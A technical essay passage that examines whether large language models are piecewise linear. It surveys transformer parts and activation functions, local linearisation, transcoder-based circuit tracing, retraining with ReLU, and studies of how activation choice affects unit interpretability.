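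Bagrow and Bongard let S2KAN keep splines wherever they were useful. On the concrete and power plant tasks, it typically kept none. In one of the power plant networks, they could trace the effect of air temperature through a decreasing polynomial and then through the sum of a straight line and a sine. When the temperature rose by four degrees, the predicted output fell by 6.25 megawatts, and this path accounted for 0.92 megawatts of the fall.

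## Language models, which are not piecewise linear

Large language models are not piecewise linear, and replacing their smooth units with ReLUs would not make them so. The sixth premise of the argument for pieces, that the networks people use are made of them, is therefore false for these models. Researchers can still recover linear pieces from them, but only for one input at a time, or by replacing or retraining part of the model.

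### The parts of a transformer

A transformer represents each token of a text as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's list using the lists of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block of ordinary units then processes each list separately. Normalisation usually comes before each step, and each step adds its output to the token's list.

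| Part | What it computes | Piecewise linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices, additions | weighted sums | yes |
| Normalisation | a list divided by its own typical size | no |
| Attention weights | softmax of products of weighted sums | no |
| Attention output | attention weights times further weighted sums | only with the weights held fixed |
| Feed-forward block with ReLU | ReLU of weighted sums | yes |
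| Feed-forward block with squared ReLU | squares of those | no, but piecewise quadratic |
| Feed-forward block with GELU | GELU of weighted sums | no |
| Feed-forward block with SwiGLU | SiLU of one weighted sum times another | no |

RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13), and all its outputs in two dimensions lie on one circle. An affine map can send a whole patch of the plane into a circle only if it sends every point in the patch to the same place. RMSNorm gives different outputs for inputs in different directions, so it has no linear region. Exact methods still apply, because the divisor r is the positive number with 2r² = x₁² + x₂², and Tarski's procedure can handle polynomial conditions like these.

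Attention is further from piecewise linear. The model scores how much a token should draw on each earlier one by multiplying two sets of weighted sums together, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For two tokens with scores s₁ and s₂, the first one's weight is sigmoid(s₁ − s₂). The model then multiplies the weights by further weighted sums. Replacing softmax with a piecewise-linear function would still leave these products of computed quantities, which also make transformers hard to verify. A transformer is therefore not piecewise linear even if all its units are ReLUs.

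### What current models use

The original transformer of 2017 used ReLU. GELU became the standard choice with BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts, and SwiGLU is now widespread. *PowLU* (2026) says the field moved away from ReLU because its kink at zero made training unstable, and doesn't give ease of analysis as a factor. SwiGLU can be unstable too, because it multiplies two sums and so grows quadratically.

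In the April 2026 update of *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of open-weight models, Raschka reports that SwiGLU has replaced functions like GELU. Exceptions include Meta's older OPT models, which use ReLU, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which uses squared ReLU.

Nemotron 3 Nano has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about a tenth of them for each token. Most of its feed-forward capacity is in groups of 128 small networks, called experts, and a router picks six from each group for every token. Each expert is exactly piecewise quadratic in its own input. The router adds sharp boundaries, because different weights apply whenever its choice changes, and there are about 5.4 billion ways to choose six experts from 128. But the router also uses sigmoids to scale the experts' outputs, so the block is not piecewise polynomial.

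The model also contains attention layers and Mamba layers, a recurrent alternative to attention. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that also contains both. Other models mix several kinds of attention. Raschka reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Kimi K3.1 Pro combines 69 layers of one kind with 24 of another. Both kinds multiply quantities that depend on the input, so mixing them doesn't bring these models any closer to being piecewise linear.

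### Blending the pieces

A smooth unit can nevertheless behave almost like a ReLU unit. ReLU, SiLU and GELU each multiply their input by a gate:

| Function | Gate | Value at 0.5 | Value at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 if x is positive, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| SiLU | sigmoid(x) | 0.311 | 4.967 |
| GELU | Φ(x) | 0.346 | 4.999999 |

The GELU gate is the probability that a random threshold, drawn from the standard normal distribution, lies below x. The SiLU gate is the same probability for a threshold drawn from the logistic distribution, which is more spread out. For ReLU, the threshold is always zero. The three functions are nearly equal at x = 5, but at x = 0.5 SiLU is 38% below ReLU and GELU is 31% below.

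The gap between GELU and ReLU is never more than 0.17, and rescaling the weights can shrink it. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by γ and dividing its outgoing weights by γ changes the gap to |x|Φ(−γ|x|), which is at most 0.17/γ. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) uses this formula to extend a theorem about transformers with ReLU units to GELU, without any extra layers or units.

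Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, explain where the gradual gate comes from. They treat a ReLU unit as a choice between two regions, one with the formula 0 and one with the formula z, where z is the unit's weighted sum. The unit picks the region whose formula gives the larger value. Now suppose that the inputs come from noisy clusters, one per region, so that nobody can be sure which region an input belongs to. Under their model, the probability of the "on" region is

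e^z / (e^z + e^0) = sigmoid(z)

Averaging the two formulas with these probabilities gives z · sigmoid(z), which is SiLU. A setting β between 0 and 1 controls how sharp the choice is. At β = ½ the result is SiLU, and as β approaches 1 it approaches ReLU. As β approaches 0, the gate approaches ½ for every input and the unit becomes linear. Other researchers had found this family, known as swish, by experiment. Balestriero and Baraniuk point out that the hard choice discards information about how far an input is from the boundary.

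For a whole layer, the blend covers every activation pattern. In the three-unit network f, the sums at (0.25, 0.25) are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5. With SiLU in place of ReLU, the gates are therefore 0.56, 0.56 and 0.38, and the output is 0.66 instead of 0.5. Averaging the affine formulas for all eight patterns, each weighted by its probability, gives the same output. The ReLU network's pattern at this point (on, on, off) gets only 20% of the weight, and the pattern that never occurs in the ReLU network gets 7%. If the sums were 20 times as large, the ReLU network's pattern would get 98.7%.

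So an input's region is a good guide to how a smooth layer behaves only if most of the sums are far from zero. In this sense, the regions of GPT-2, which Black and colleagues clustered, have blurred edges. The averaging also applies to one layer at a time. Each layer passes only the average to the next, so a deep SiLU network is not a weighted average of the affine maps of a deep ReLU network.

### Freezing the gates for one input

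For a single text, we can remove the curves by treating the gates as constants. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other open models with up to 70 billion parameters. He ran each model on a text and recorded the curved factor in every feed-forward unit, the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation. When these are held fixed, only matrix multiplications and additions remain. Many of these models have no biases, so their output is the sum of the tokens' input vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix.

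The result matches the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand at lower numerical precision. The method needs no training, but the matrices are large and differ for every text. For Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 9.4 million entries.

The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because for any input other than zero, infinitely many matrices give the right output. The choice of what to freeze determines which one we get. Suppose a SwiGLU unit computes SiLU(x₁) × x₂, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so its output is 5.28. If we freeze the SiLU factor, as Golden does, the unit becomes 1.76 x₂, which attributes the whole output to x₂. If we instead freeze x₂ and the sigmoid inside the SiLU, the unit becomes 2.64 x₁, which also reproduces the output exactly but attributes all of it to x₁.

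The frozen coefficients also don't predict what happens when the input changes. For SiLU at 0.5, the frozen gate gives a coefficient of 0.62, but the true slope is 0.74. With ReLU the two numbers agree, except at the kink, and stay constant within each linear region. Golden says that the models are not piecewise linear and that his matrices hold only at the exact input. He adds that this may matter less for language, since the inputs are separate tokens with nothing in between. But changing one word still means computing a new set of matrices, and the old ones give no guarantee about the new input.

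The content of the matrices is better evidence that they are useful. A few directions account for most of each matrix, and Golden translated these directions into the nearest tokens. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B gave nothing intelligible, the middle layers gave general words about bridges, and later layers gave place names around San Francisco. In a pilot test, he mixed a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" into Qwen 3 8B while it was describing a painting, and the model described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge.

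### Replacing the units with sparse features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which keeps the frozen attention and normalisation but replaces the smooth units. It builds on the transcoder of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, a wide layer trained to imitate a feed-forward block with only a few of the layer's features active at a time. In Anthropic's version, each feature is a JumpReLU unit, which outputs zero when its input is below a threshold and the input itself when it is above. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.

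For a given prompt, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights and normalisation divisors.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the learned features, and add back whatever the features fail to reproduce as separate error terms.
3. Split the sum that reaches each active feature into contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors. These contributions are exact, because everything between one feature and the next is now linear.
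4. Remove the weakest contributions and draw the rest as a graph.

The replacement is made of linear pieces, with jumps at the thresholds, and its graphs can be readable. In one example, a model was given the N and completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The graph had a path from each of the last three words to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 directly promotes answers that end in 5.

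The replacement reproduces the model's output exactly for that prompt only because the error terms make up the difference. Without them, and with attention running normally, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The features' average error in reproducing the feed-forward outputs was about 11.5% for the small model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 30 million.

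Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of intervening on the model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

The frozen attention leaves a more serious gap. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The model presumably attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it, but the graph doesn't show this. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the model copied the letter of the right answer but not how it determined which answer was right.

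Training the features takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Each graph still covers only one prompt. The weights between features apply to every prompt, but the researchers found most of them hard to interpret outside narrow tasks such as addition.

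Later work has raised doubts about the features that write to many layers. These features make graphs shorter, for instance by merging a chain of seven steps about Copenhagen into one layer, but the original model may really take those steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a logic problem with a known solution. The features replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models.

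The kinks in the features may also contribute to the error. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) trained sparse replacements for feed-forward blocks with different activation functions. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacements with ReLU or GELU had almost ten times the error of those with the model's own gated SiLU units. GELU is smooth but did not help there, so the product of two sums in the gated units probably matters more than smoothness. In other comparisons, though, GELU cut ReLU's error by up to half.

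### Retraining the model with ReLU

We can also change a smooth model instead of approximating it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, replaced the GELU in Falcon 7B and the SiLU in Llama 7B with ReLU and continued training. They did this to make the models faster, since a computer can skip multiplications by the zeros that ReLU outputs. In a second version, they also added ReLUs after the normalisation steps. The table shows average accuracy on nine language tasks.

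| Model | Original | ReLU in feed-forward blocks | ReLU after normalisation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 66.8% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B | 68.4% | 67.1% | 66.4% |

The retraining used 30 billion tokens for the first version and 50 billion for the second, or 3% to 5% of Llama's original training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect more training to narrow the gap. When they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, ReLU, SiLU and GELU performed about equally well, although ReLU sometimes needed slightly longer training. So choosing ReLU at the start seems to have little downside, at least for models of that size.

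This is the only one of the three methods whose pieces hold for every input. There is no approximation error either, because the retrained model is the one people would use. But an analysis of it doesn't explain the original model, which may work differently. The pieces are also confined to the feed-forward blocks, because attention and normalisation stay as they were. Falcon's feed-forward blocks become piecewise linear, while Llama's become piecewise quadratic because they multiply a ReLU by a second weighted sum. Pearce and colleagues' conversion of TinyLlama to bilinear layers removes both the curved activation function and the pieces from the feed-forward blocks.

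An analyst might benefit more from units that output zero than from units that are piecewise linear. The first conversion raised the share of Falcon's feed-forward units that were off for a typical token from 1% to 94%, which leaves far fewer contributions to trace. In Llama, the share rose from 0% to 62%.

### Are kinked units easier to read?

Some smooth activation functions make units easier to interpret than the usual ones do. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed one for this purpose, called SoLU. It replaces the separate gate for each unit with a softmax across the layer:

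SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The gates now add up to 1, so a larger gate on one unit means smaller gates on the others. Four units that each have a sum of 1 will each output only ¼, but a unit with a sum of 4 will output nearly 4 if the other three sums are 0. This should make the network more likely to give a feature its own unit than to spread it across many.

To test this, Elhage and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each unit most strongly, without knowing which model the unit came from. They called a unit interpretable if, within a minute or two, they could find one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 units from each version, that is a rise from about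 20 units to about 25, which could easily be chance.

With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the lost performance, but probably also let the models pass on hidden features. SoLU makes a feature spread over many units very small, so someone who looked only at the SoLU outputs could easily miss it, but normalisation can then enlarge it again. In an informal check of one unit that responded to "left" and "right", many more unrelated texts appeared among its weak activations after normalisation than before. Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about their test, because a unit's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones.

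Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, compares activation functions more directly. He trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small and changed only the feed-forward units, using GELU, ReLU, the sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU that never quite reaches zero). He predicted from the weights which inputs drive a unit most strongly and checked the predictions against the unit's behaviour. For GELU, he recovered 58.9% of the top eight inputs, 37 times as many as expected by chance, but did worse than chance further down the ranking. For the sigmoid and softplus, the predictions were about as good as the method allows throughout the ranking. ReLU also made units easier to interpret, but reduced accuracy.

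Oskin's explanation is that the sigmoid and softplus preserve order, so a larger sum always gives a larger output. GELU falls until about −0.75 and then rises, so two different sums can give the same output. ReLU never falls, but it turns every negative sum into zero and loses their order. On this account, a unit's inputs are readable because its curve always rises, and straight pieces are neither necessary nor sufficient. The drawback is that a sigmoid or softplus unit is never completely off. Adding a new fact to a GELU model took one spare unit, but in the sigmoid and softplus models the edit needed a second part to stop the fact from affecting every text.

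These models are small, and the test covers only what a unit reads from its input, not what the whole network does with it. A high score can also accompany failed training. Among eight GELU models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, the three whose training failed scored higher on a version of this measure (41% to 49%) than the five that succeeded (34% to 38%).
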